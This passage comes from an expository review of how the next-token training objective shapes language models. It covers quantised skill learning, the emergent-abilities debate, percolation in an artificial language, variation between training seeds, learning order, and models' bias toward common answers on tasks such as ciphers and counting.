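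$$L_n = a+(b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k \;\approx\; a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

The sum runs over the quanta the network still lacks, and approximating it by an integral gives the power of $n$. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to the size of the network. The loss above $a$ then falls as a power of network size, as researchers find when they fit scaling laws.

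The model also gives a forecast for individual abilities. If a network needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn a quantum, then a quantum that helps one-tenth as often needs ten times as much training data. The number of parameters needed grows more slowly, because it depends on how many more-common quanta the network learns first. With $\alpha=0.4$, that rarer quantum needs a network about five times as large. Michaud and colleagues suggest that people could forecast capabilities this way if they could estimate how often a skill would help predict the training text.

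To test the idea, they built a dataset that fits their assumptions. Each input named one of 500 subtasks and supplied 100 random bits. The network had to work out whether the sum of three of those bits was odd or even, and each subtask used its own three. A network that hasn't learned a subtask can only guess, which gives a loss of one bit on that subtask. Once it learns the subtask, that loss falls close to zero. With $\alpha=0.4$, the most common subtask makes up about a third of the data, and the hundredth most common makes up about one sample in 1,800. A network that has learned only the 99 most common subtasks has an average loss of about 0.065 bits, and learning the hundredth lowers that by less than 1 per cent.

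When Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on this data, the loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers built the required structure into the data, so it doesn't show that natural language has that structure. All the subtasks were equally hard, so little besides frequency could have determined their order.

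For natural text, Michaud and colleagues measured how well models of different sizes from the open Pythia family predicted about 10 million tokens. The loss dropped sharply at one model size on some tokens, but on most it fell over several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta, much as some inherited traits depend on several genes. This would reconcile the gradual improvement with their hypothesis, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any gradual curve. They describe the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete as probably their riskiest, and concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. The sharp drops are also uncertain evidence, because some could be noise when there is only one training run at each size.

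*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) uses the structure of the data to derive the power law of subtasks that Michaud and colleagues had assumed. Its model suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. If so, a network would still have learned more of a common skill than of a rare one at any given time, but neither skill would appear at a definite moment.

### Grouping examples by their gradients

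Forecasting abilities from their frequencies requires a list of the quanta in natural language, which nobody has. Michaud and colleagues tried to extract such a list from a trained model. For each token, they computed the *gradient* of the loss, which measures how the loss on that token would change if each parameter changed slightly. If the model uses the same internal mechanism for two predictions, the same parameters should affect both in similar ways, so the two gradients should point in similar directions.

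They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. They scaled each token's gradient to the same length, measured the angle between every pair, and used a standard clustering method to group tokens with similar gradients. In one group, the model was continuing a numbered sequence. The tokens were different numbers, so they shared the rule and not the output. In most groups the model predicted the same token each time, but usually also for the same reason. Many of the groups made sense, but not all.

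If the quantisation model is right, the sizes of these groups should follow the power law that the scaling curve implies. The loss of the Pythia models gave $\alpha=0.083$, so the size of a group should fall as its rank to the power −1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That alone would allow any $\alpha$ from about 0.04 to 0.44. Learning ten times as many quanta would cut the excess loss by 9 per cent at the low end of this range and by 64 per cent at the high end, so the measurement is of little use for predicting when the next skill will appear.

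### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. Typically, accuracy stays at the level of guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks as examples.

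A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the method of scoring could produce the climb. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten tokens are right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$:

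| Accuracy on each token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Share of answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 on each token raises the share of correct answers by only about 11 percentage points, while the smaller step from 0.80 to 0.99 raises it by 79. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. On 100 questions, the model in the first row would most likely score zero, and people might conclude that it had no ability.

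Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 family models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When they counted only fully correct answers, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved gradually with model size. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model gave fully correct answers more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, over 92 per cent of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

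The formula assumes that errors are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not. With an accuracy of 0.90 on each token, a model would get no answer fully right if it made exactly one mistake in every answer, but would get 90 per cent right if all its mistakes fell in the same tenth of the answers. In the arithmetic tests, however, accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

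One objection is that for some tasks only a fully correct answer is useful. The bank in the first section, for example, would have no use for a model that usually gets one digit of a sum wrong. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is about both what counts as mastering a task and the mathematical form of the metric.

This seems right, but it supports only the claim that the jump matters. Wei and colleagues also claimed that such abilities are unpredictable, and a sharp curve can be predictable. Anyone who can forecast the per-token accuracy can raise it to the tenth power to predict the share of correct answers. The forecast must be accurate, because a small percentage error in per-token accuracy becomes roughly ten times as large in the result. If the true value is 0.90 and the forecast is 0.88, the predicted share is 0.28 instead of 0.35.

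Another objection is that some jumps remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice benchmarks by the probability they assigned to the right answer. Performance still improved only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that jumps also persist on other tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

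The survey also criticises how Schaeffer and colleagues identified emergence on BIG-Bench. Their score divides the total gain across a family of models by the typical gain from one size to the next, and the survey gives the threshold as 100. If four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the total gain is 85 points and the typical gain is 10, so the emergence score is only 8.5. Most people would call the rise from 20 to 90 per cent sudden, so a test this strict may miss real jumps.

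Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a graph of exact-match accuracy can't establish that a model changed suddenly. They showed how smooth progress can look sudden, but some progress may still be sudden.

### Sudden learning in an artificial language

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a claim of emergence is stronger when it holds under a different metric, prompt or data subset, and when it includes a mechanism. These checks are difficult on natural text because nobody knows exactly what there is to learn, so Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) invented a language for *A Percolation Model of Emergence*.

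In this language, a grammar sets the order of the parts of speech, and *type constraints* determine which words can go together. For example, "walk" can apply to a man but not to a telephone. The language had 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes such as "human". A small transformer learned to generate sentences, unscramble them, and generate sentences containing given words. Each training step used new sentences, so the number of steps also measures the amount of data.

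The transformer learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly went from almost never combining subjects, verbs and objects correctly to almost always doing so. Shortly afterwards, it improved sharply at unscrambling sentences and at using given words. The loss on the individual tasks also dropped abruptly, although the total loss fell more smoothly. Loss is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain these drops. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) makes a similar argument from several continuous measures that changed abruptly at the same time.

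Later in training, the transformer began to pair nouns with descriptive properties that they had never appeared with in its training data. Memorising the pairs in that data would have earned it at most about 20 per cent on a test of valid pairs, but it scored 30 to 35 per cent. Lubana and colleagues explain this with *percolation*, in which scattered connections suddenly link up into one large network.

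Nouns and properties can be drawn as a graph, with a line between a noun and a property whenever they occur together in a sentence. If "lawyer" and "man" both occur with "walk", and "man" also occurs with "stoic", then a path of three lines leads from "lawyer" to "stoic". The path is a reason to think that lawyers can be stoic, even if no sentence has described one that way. When there are few lines, the words form many small connected groups, and there are few such paths. Past a critical number of lines, one large group forms and quickly takes in much of the rest. For $E$ nouns and $K$ properties connected at random, the critical number is about $\sqrt{EK}$. In a single class of the invented language, with 90 nouns and 1,800 properties, this is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs.

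Training on more sentences adds more lines, so the data needed to reach this point should grow with $\sqrt K$ if the number of nouns stays the same. Four times as many descriptive properties should therefore take twice as much data. Lubana and colleagues trained transformers on languages with different numbers of descriptive properties, and the start of the later phase shifted by about the predicted amount. The transformers still learned the grammar and the rules for subjects, verbs and objects at the same points in training, as expected, because those rules had not changed.

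By the standard of the first section, this is somewhere between an explanation and a prediction. Lubana and colleagues present the percolation model to account for a delay they had already observed. But the exponent of one half comes from the mathematics of random graphs, and the experiments could easily have shown a different one.

The point at which the network began to unscramble descriptive sentences shifted with $K^{3/2}$, where $K$ is the number of properties, so four times as many properties took eight times as much data. Lubana and colleagues don't explain this exponent, but they suggest that the network needs extra time to build the machinery for unscrambling on top of the rules it has learned. Even with a complete description of the data, they could predict when the transformer would generalise a regularity, but not when it would acquire an ability that depended on it. They also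 predicted only the ratio between two amounts of data, and had to run the experiment to find the absolute number of steps.

### Variation between training runs

The discussion so far has left out chance, which can change when an ability appears even if model size and dataset stay the same. A number called the *seed* determines the random parameter values at the start of training and the random order of the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many networks that differed only in their seeds and found that some acquired an ability while others did not.

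Zhao and colleagues trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of networks that added the longer numbers well and one of networks that mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with network size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once the successful cluster became the larger one.

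This matters for the graphs in the emergence debate. Suppose the chance of success is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at five increasing sizes. A researcher who trains one network at each size has a 57 per cent chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, which could come at any of the four larger sizes, depending on luck. In most other cases, a larger network will fail where a smaller one succeeded. Training a large language model is expensive, so researchers usually have only one run at each size.

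Zhao and colleagues also replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token in the answer. The two clusters remained, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them. One change with size did seem abrupt. No network with fewer than three layers, or fewer than two attention heads per layer, could add the longer numbers, but some succeeded as soon as models reached those sizes. These sizes were well below the one at which most networks succeeded, so the smallest model that can learn an ability may be much smaller than the one in which people first notice it.

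Training hundreds of larger models from scratch would have taken too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues took two pretrained models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then continued training on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 80 random seeds for each mixture. When 5 per cent of the mixture was MMLU, most of the smaller models scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, they split into two clusters, one close to zero and one at or above 25 per cent, the score for guessing. When MMLU made up more than 20 per cent of the mixture, all 80 scored at least 25 per cent. The larger model did so consistently even when only 10 per cent of the mixture was MMLU.

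These models differed mainly in whether they had learned how to answer a multiple-choice question, which is a modest ability. It is also unclear how closely retraining part of one model imitates 80 independent pretraining runs. Still, the loss on MMLU fell into clusters while the overall training loss did not. The average that training minimises therefore gave little sign that the models had divided into two groups.

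Training examples sometimes fit two rules equally well. In another experiment, transformers learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training questions fitted both the correct rule, based on grammatical structure, and another based on word order, but other sentences in the data could favour one of them. When 90 per cent of those sentences favoured the structural rule, three-layer networks scored around 70 per cent on a test where the two rules gave different answers, and applied neither consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the word-order rule.

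These results support part of the quantisation model, since individual networks often either have an ability or lack it. But they are evidence against the idea that every network of a given size has learned the same quanta. Michaud and colleagues had seen a hint of this in their toy experiment, where the results were noisier for different network sizes than for different amounts of data, possibly because the initial parameters influenced which subtasks a network learned.

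### The order in which models learn

The order in which models learn skills may be more stable than the timing. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes the *Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis*, which holds that models acquire skills in a similar order during pretraining, learning simple skills before the more complex ones built from them.

Liu and colleagues tested it on open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from four families, whose developers had published copies saved during training. Of the 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as copying a string, making a plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chained simple tasks together. Turning "run" into "RUNNING", for example, requires both the -ing form and capital letters. For each model and task, they found the first saved copy that answered at least 80 per cent of the questions exactly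 right. They then ranked each model's tasks by when in training that copy was saved.

They then compared the rankings of 45 pairs of models using rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Copying came early in every model, followed by changes of case, then plurals and verb forms, then translation. Multi-step arithmetic and the harder combinations came late or never. The correlation was 0.87 even between Amber, whose training data leaned towards ordinary language, and Crystal, whose training data leaned towards code.

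Combined tasks appeared no earlier than their parts, as expected, in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the combined task appeared before one of its parts, and in 3 it appeared before both. All three of these involved finding the first letter of a text. One possible reason a model managed a combination before its parts is that the prompt for the simple task was harder to follow.

The stable order also depends on the fixed accuracy threshold. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached 80 per cent of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50. They point out that a weak model can reach most of a poor best score early without being able to do the task, so the fixed threshold is probably the better measure. But even if all skills improved gradually and together, easy tasks would cross a fixed threshold before hard ones. The common order is evidence of relative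 difficulty, but doesn't show that any skill arrived suddenly. Some of the agreement may also come from tasks that neither model in a pair ever learned, because Liu and colleagues placed all such tasks together at the end of the ranking.

It is unclear how much of this order comes from the objective. The quantisation model would explain it by frequency, since copying reduces loss on far more text than multi-step arithmetic does. The Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis explains it by dependence, since a network can hardly put a translated word into capitals before it can translate. The two explanations often predict the same order because component skills tend to be more common than their combinations. Separating them would require training models on text in which a combined skill is common and its parts are rare. Liu and colleagues compared existing models, so they could not vary frequency independently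 of dependence.

Liu and colleagues could also reconstruct when a model had learned a combined task without testing its earlier copies on that task. For each task, they averaged the model's internal state just before it answered, using only prompts it answered correctly. Tasks with similar averages tended to have similar learning curves, so they estimated the curve of a left-out task from the curves of similar tasks. The average $R^2$ was between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model, and the typical error was between 7 and 20 percentage points of accuracy. When they used only simple tasks, the error grew by about 13 points on average, so simple tasks alone were a poor guide to when the model would learn a combined task.

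This method can't yet forecast a new ability. It needs prompts that the model has answered correctly, so the model must already do the task at least sometimes. It also uses the learning curves of other tasks from the same training run.

Average loss is therefore the easiest of these to predict, followed by the approximate order in which simple skills appear. Timing is much harder. Liu and colleagues found that when a given task emerged varied between models, even when the order was similar. To forecast a skill's timing from the objective, a developer would need to know how often the skill helps with prediction, how many examples a network needs to learn it, and which other skills must come first. In the quantisation model, overestimating that frequency tenfold would make the forecast amount of data ten times too small. If results vary with the seed, as they did for Zhao and colleagues, the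 right forecast for a given model size is a probability. A developer who trains only one model of that size could know the exact probability and still not know whether the model will have the ability.

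## Why are language models more accurate when the right answer is a common one?

Next-token prediction teaches a model how common different pieces of text are. When the model can't work out an answer with certainty, its output leans towards the more common candidates, which makes it more accurate if the right answer is common and less accurate if it is rare. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted this pattern from the training objective and then found it in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The journal version, published in *PNAS* in 2024, extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0.

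This is probably the best-known derivation of a graded property from an objective. It consists of three predictions about a model's accuracy:

- It should be higher when the correct output is probable text.
- It should be higher on tasks that are common in the training data than on equally complex tasks that are rare.
- It should sometimes be higher when the input is probable text, but this effect should be weaker and less regular.

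Surprisingly, accuracy should depend on how probable the task, the answer and the input are even when a fixed rule determines the answer, as in putting words in reverse order. McCoy and colleagues compare such effects to human back pain, which makes sense only because our body plan evolved for walking on four legs. Their argument is at what Marr called the computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves rather than the mechanism it uses.

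### The Bayesian argument

Bayes' rule relates the probability of an output given an input to two other quantities:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\;\propto\;P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\;P(\text{output}).$$

The first factor on the right, the *likelihood*, measures how well the output fits the input. The second, the *prior*, measures how common the output is regardless of the input.

Rot-13 is a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". Anyone who has mastered the cipher knows that "bjy" can only be "owl". The likelihood of "own" is zero, so it makes no difference that "own" is the more common word. But a neural network's estimate of that likelihood is rarely exactly zero. If it is even slightly above zero, the prior, which favours "own", starts to matter.

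Suppose a model's evidence favours the right answer over a single rival by 50 to 1. If the two answers are equally common, the model gives the right one a probability of 50/51, or 98 per cent. If the rival is 200 times as common, the same evidence leaves odds of 50 to 200, and the probability falls to 20 per cent.

These percentages are the model's accuracy if we sample answers according to its probabilities. McCoy and colleagues instead picked the most probable token at each step. A model in this example would then always be right in the first case and always wrong in the second. But the strength of the evidence varies between questions, so over many questions accuracy would still fall gradually as the right answers became rarer.

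McCoy and colleagues say only that the network's behaviour should resemble that of a system that calculates a prior and a likelihood. Their argument doesn't require the network to calculate either.

Favouring common answers is also a sensible way to use uncertain evidence. For example, a clerk copying faded handwriting might read a word correctly 50 times out of 51, where the word is always one of two and one is 200 times as common as the other. Trusting every reading would make 98.0 per cent of the copies correct, while always writing the common word would make 99.5 per cent correct but get every rare word wrong. Training minimises average prediction error over text in which some words are much more common than others, so it favours predictors that take frequency into account.

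The other two predictions are that a model should make more mistakes on rare tasks and on rare inputs. If it has seen few examples of a task, it will have a poor estimate of which outputs fit which inputs. The same reasoning applies to rare inputs, but McCoy and colleagues expected this effect to be patchy because networks often generalise well to new inputs of a familiar kind. They thought that generalising to a new task would be harder.

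### Tests with common and rare answers

A model that gets everything right, or everything wrong, can't show a difference between common and rare answers. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose tasks that were hard for the models of the time, though most of the tasks have simple solutions. They described each task in the prompt and, in most experiments, asked for the answer without step-by-step reasoning. Several tasks involve single letters, so they also checked that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which read longer tokens, could spell. Both models spelled more than 99 per cent of 1,000 words correctly.

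The tasks with sentences as answers started from 100 sentences published by a news service. Another language model made less probable versions by replacing some of the words with unlikely ones that kept the sentence grammatical. The least probable versions were these altered sentences with all but the first and last words shuffled. A question about people building a bridge became one about dogs climbing a jungle, and then a jumble of the same words. The acronym task used single words instead, from common ones such as "stopped" to rare ones such as "gamelin".

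GPT-4's accuracy was higher for the most probable answers on every task:

| Task | Most probable answers | Least probable answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% | 38 |
| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% | 44 |
| Turning Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% | 55 |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% | 81 |
| Forming an acronym from first letters | 76% | 67% | 9 |

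In the article task, the input is nearly the same as the output, so when the answer is rare, the input is rare too. McCoy and colleagues ran further experiments to separate the two effects and concluded that the rarity of the output was probably what lowered accuracy.

The effect was statistically significant in 23 of the 25 combinations of these five tasks with the five models in the 2024 paper. The exceptions were Gemini 1.0 on the cipher, where it got every answer wrong, and Claude 3 on acronyms.

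A more demanding test is to predict which wrong answer a model will give. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences and changed one word in each to a similar but unlikely one, such as "own" to "owl" or "others" to "otters". They encoded the altered sentences in rot-13 and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode them. Both models produced the original sentence more often than the correct, altered one. The difficulty of decoding unusual text would not by itself explain why the errors so often matched the more common sentence.

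When GPT-4 had to decode a rare cipher, its answers were sometimes unrelated to the input. It decoded one message about a university professor as the start of Hamlet's soliloquy. This also fits the argument, because when the evidence hardly distinguishes between outputs, the output depends mostly on the prior, which favours common text such as famous quotations.

Some errors fit this argument less well. In one message in a rare cipher, GPT-4 turned "decision" into "decryption", a much less common word. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, which mentioned ciphers and so made related words more likely. We could save the argument by letting the prior depend on the whole prompt. But unless we also fix in advance how much each part of the prompt counts, the argument could then explain a great many mistakes after the fact.

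Counting is a useful test because some numbers are more common than others for reasons that have little to do with how hard they are to count to. People write 30 more often than 29, for example. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one list, but also answered 30 for a list of 29. McCoy and colleagues gave models lists of 1 to 100 words and found that accuracy often spiked at multiples of ten.

Smaller numbers are both more common and easier to count to, so McCoy and colleagues compared how strongly accuracy was related to a number's frequency and to its size. GPT-4's accuracy at counting words had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how common the number was, and 0.70 in absolute value with its size. In another test, they picked numbers that were at least twice as common as either neighbouring number. The common numbers and their neighbours had the same average size, but the models were much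 more accurate on the common ones.

### Rare tasks and rare inputs

A message can be encoded by shifting every letter between 1 and 25 places along the alphabet, and an algorithm that decodes one shift works for all the others. McCoy and colleagues counted how often each shift occurs in a large corpus of web text. The most common were 1 (the simplest example), 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13 (which people use online to hide spoilers). GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of those shifts, but less than 3 per cent with any other. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned something more general, but it too was best at 13.

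The same pattern appeared in other pairs of tasks. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the training data contain many examples of it. Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 is no harder but has no such use, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 did much worse at it. All five models were better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order, which McCoy and colleagues estimate is 150 times rarer.

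They also tested the models on versions of Pig Latin, a children's language that moves the first consonants of each word to the end and adds "-ay". The versions differ only in what they add to words that begin with a vowel, so "and" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". The models were still generally better at translating into the versions that occur more often in web text.

The probability of the input affected accuracy less than the probability of the answer did, as predicted. When GPT-4 encoded ordinary English into rot-13, its accuracy was 21 per cent for the most probable sentences and 11 per cent for the least probable. On most of the other tasks, the probability of the input had little or no effect. In the 2023 paper's counting tests, one model was slightly more accurate on less probable inputs when counting words, and the other was when counting letters and emojis.

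Birthdays were the large exception. A date of birth can't be worked out from a name, so a model can give the date only if it has learned it for that person. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99 per cent of the public figures mentioned most often online and 23 per cent of those mentioned least often.

Rot-13 is useful for comparing the effects of rare inputs and rare outputs because encoding and decoding are the same operation. Both shift each letter by 13 places, and doing this twice restores the original text. Decoding turns gibberish into English, and encoding does the reverse. GPT-4 decoded ordinary sentences with 51 per cent accuracy but encoded them with only 21 per cent. Since the operation is the same, the difference presumably comes from the text, and a rare output seems to reduce accuracy more than a rare input does. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that people usually describe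 decoding as moving backwards through the alphabet, but that should make decoding harder than encoding.

### The size of the effect

A perfect predictor would show almost none of these effects on tasks with a fixed rule. It would give "own" zero likelihood of being the answer to "bjy", and no prior, however high, can make up for that. A slight bias toward common answers might remain, because people who post decoded messages online sometimes correct typos as they go. McCoy and colleagues also say that the prior shouldn't matter on these tasks in principle, but does in practice because the model's likelihoods are imperfect.

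The derivation therefore depends on how far the model falls short of the optimum. In the earlier example, everything can stay the same except the strength of the model's evidence:

| Evidence for the right answer | Accuracy if both answers are equally common | Accuracy if the right one is 200 times rarer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50.0% | 0.5% | 49.5 |
| 14 to 1 | 93.3% | 6.5% | 86.8 |
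| 50 to 1 | 98.0% | 20.0% | 78.0 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 83.3% | 16.6 |
| 100,000 to 1 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 0.2 |

The model does better on the common answer in every row, as we would expect from the argument. But the size of the effect ranges from a fifth of a point to 87 points, and the formula for the loss doesn't determine how large it will be for a given model. That depends on how many examples the model saw, what its architecture can compute, how long it trained, and whether it works through the problem before answering.

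The difference in accuracy between common and rare answers also grows before it shrinks as a model improves. A model with useless evidence does badly even on common answers, so an improvement can at first help it more with those than with rare ones. A better model is therefore not necessarily less sensitive to how common the answer is.

Deciphering is rarely needed, so by the loss-budget argument a model can have a low average loss even if its evidence about a deciphered message is imperfect. But we can't tell from this argument whether that evidence gives odds of 50 to 1 or 1,000 to 1.

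The four sentence tasks used the same three kinds of answer, but the gap in GPT-4's accuracy between the most and least probable answers ranged from 38 to 81 percentage points. Shuffled sentences are surely far more than 200 times rarer than ordinary ones, yet GPT-4 still reversed 53 per cent of them correctly. Its evidence on that task must have been much stronger than 50 to 1, unless the prior influenced it less than Bayes' rule implies.

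A stronger version of the theory would predict specific accuracy figures. We could estimate the strength of a model's evidence from its accuracy on equally common answers, then use that estimate to predict its accuracy on rarer ones. In the example, 98 per cent accuracy on equally common answers implies 20 per cent on the rarer ones. McCoy and colleagues tested whether accuracy rises with the probability of the output, but not whether it rises by the amount that Bayes' rule implies. They also claim only that one kind of question is harder for language models than another, and explicitly do not claim that models are incapable of the harder kind.

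The pattern persists with better prompting. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode ciphers step by step, it did much better overall, but it still did best on common ciphers and probable sentences. Larger models also showed the pattern, though on acronyms the gap was smaller. GPT-3.5 scored 39 per cent for the most common words and 18 per cent for the rarest, a gap of 21 points, while GPT-4 scored 76 and 67 per cent, a gap of 9 points.

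It is less clear how much of the effect comes from predicting the *next* token in particular. McCoy and colleagues expect any system that models the distribution of text to be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and any system that learns statistically to do better on common tasks. If so, the data explain most of the effect, and a model trained to fill in missing words would show it too. People may also show it, since they find probable sentences easier to process. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people are less sensitive to probability than models are on tasks like these, but they didn't give people the same tests.

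### A model trained to reason

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. The company had trained the model with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 a selection of the earlier tasks to see whether the effect persisted under this different objective.

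The newer model did much better than the older ones on many of the tasks, but it was still more accurate when the answer was probable text. On the cipher task, its accuracy was 92 per cent for the most probable sentences and 47 per cent for the least probable. It made about 84 per cent fewer errors than GPT-4 on the most probable sentences, but only about 39 per cent fewer on the least probable. The accuracy gap between them widened from 38 percentage points to 45, which can happen when the evidence for the right answer starts out weak and gets stronger.

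By contrast, o1 scored about as well on the rare version of each task as on the common one in the original tests. But many of its scores were close to 100 per cent, which left little room for a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1 lists of words that all began with *i*, so that it had to compare later letters to sort them. It did substantially better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. When they used less probable sentences for the ciphers, it also did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

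They found another trace in the length of o1's chain of thought. OpenAI hides the text from users but reports how many tokens it contains. When forming acronyms, o1 scored 100 per cent with the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent with the second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. It also used more tokens when the answer was improbable. Token counts therefore showed some difficulty that accuracy alone would have missed. For three of the five pairs of tasks, though, o1 used almost the same number of tokens for the common version and the rare one.

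McCoy and colleagues attribute o1's progress to its training for reasoning. They attribute its remaining sensitivity to how common an answer is to next-token prediction, which they assume was also part of its training. This seems plausible, but it was an easy test to pass, because if the sensitivity had disappeared, one could have said that training for reasoning had removed it. OpenAI has not published the details of the training for reasoning, so outsiders can't use o1 to work out how much each objective contributed.

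A more informative experiment would change the data and keep the rest of the training the same. Someone could train two models on the same text, except that in one corpus people hide spoilers with a shift of 12 instead of 13. If the argument is right, the model trained on that corpus should be best at a shift of 12.

The results for o1 are two years old and don't show how large the effect is in later models. A stronger model may get everything right on tasks this short, in which case researchers would need harder versions or token counts to find any difference. A model that can run code may avoid the problem altogether, because a program that shifts letters gives the same result whether or not the words are common. McCoy and colleagues found in informal tests that a version of GPT-4 did much better on their tasks when it used code.

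### Word statistics and the course of training

Language models also lean towards common text in ordinary next-word prediction, where there is no puzzle to solve. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested how well a few simple statistics could reproduce the probabilities that language models assign to words. They used more than 1,400 copies of models saved at different points in training, the largest with 12 billion parameters.

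They used three statistics: the word's frequency in the training text, its *5-gram probability* (roughly how often it follows the four words before it), and how close its meaning was to the rest of its context. For each saved copy, they fitted a weighted sum of these statistics to predict the logarithm of the model's probability for each word. The test sentences did not appear in the models' training data.

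This formula fit best early in training, when the models were doing little more than reproducing word frequencies. At that peak, it accounted for between 86 and 98 per cent of the variance in log-probability from word to word, depending on the model. After that, the influence of plain frequency fell, the influence of the preceding four words grew, and the formula's fit got worse. The fit became worst for the largest models, although the formula always accounted for at least half of the variance after the first steps of training. Michaelov and colleagues note that the largest models were starting to outperform smaller ones on standard tests at the same stage, so what the formula misses probably includes much of what makes them useful.

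We would learn little about a model's abilities even from a fit of 98 per cent. Most words in a text depend on ordinary phrasing and only a few on something like a sum, so a formula can miss those few entirely and still explain most of the variance. For the same reason, we can't use the result to predict how accurately a model will decode ciphers or count letters.

Even if such statistics fit a network's predictions well, the network may not work by looking them up. The true probability of a word also depends on how common it is and on what came just before it, so a perfect predictor's outputs would correlate with these statistics.

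Michaelov and colleagues found that the models gave common words more probability than the preceding four words justified, which is closer to the finding of McCoy and colleagues. Some of this effect may be an artefact. Most five-word sequences are rare, so counting them gives only a noisy estimate of how likely a word is to follow the previous four. The word's overall frequency then provides extra information, and even an ideal predictor would appear to favour common words.

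The study's best evidence about the objective is that networks with different architectures behaved alike. Michaelov and colleagues trained three models with different architectures (a transformer, Mamba and RWKV) on the same text in the same order. From the 80th training step onwards, the probabilities that any two of these models gave to the test words had a correlation of at least 0.93. All the models in the study, including those trained on a different corpus, went through the same phases. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction itself may be the main cause of these phases, and perhaps the decisive one.

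The comparison makes the architecture a less likely cause, at least for small models, since the Mamba and RWKV models had fewer than 170 million parameters. It can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the data, because every model predicted the next token and both corpora consisted mostly of English text. Training the same transformer on the same text to fill in missing words would be one way to start separating them.

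## Can rates of false statements and misplaced confidence be derived from the objective?

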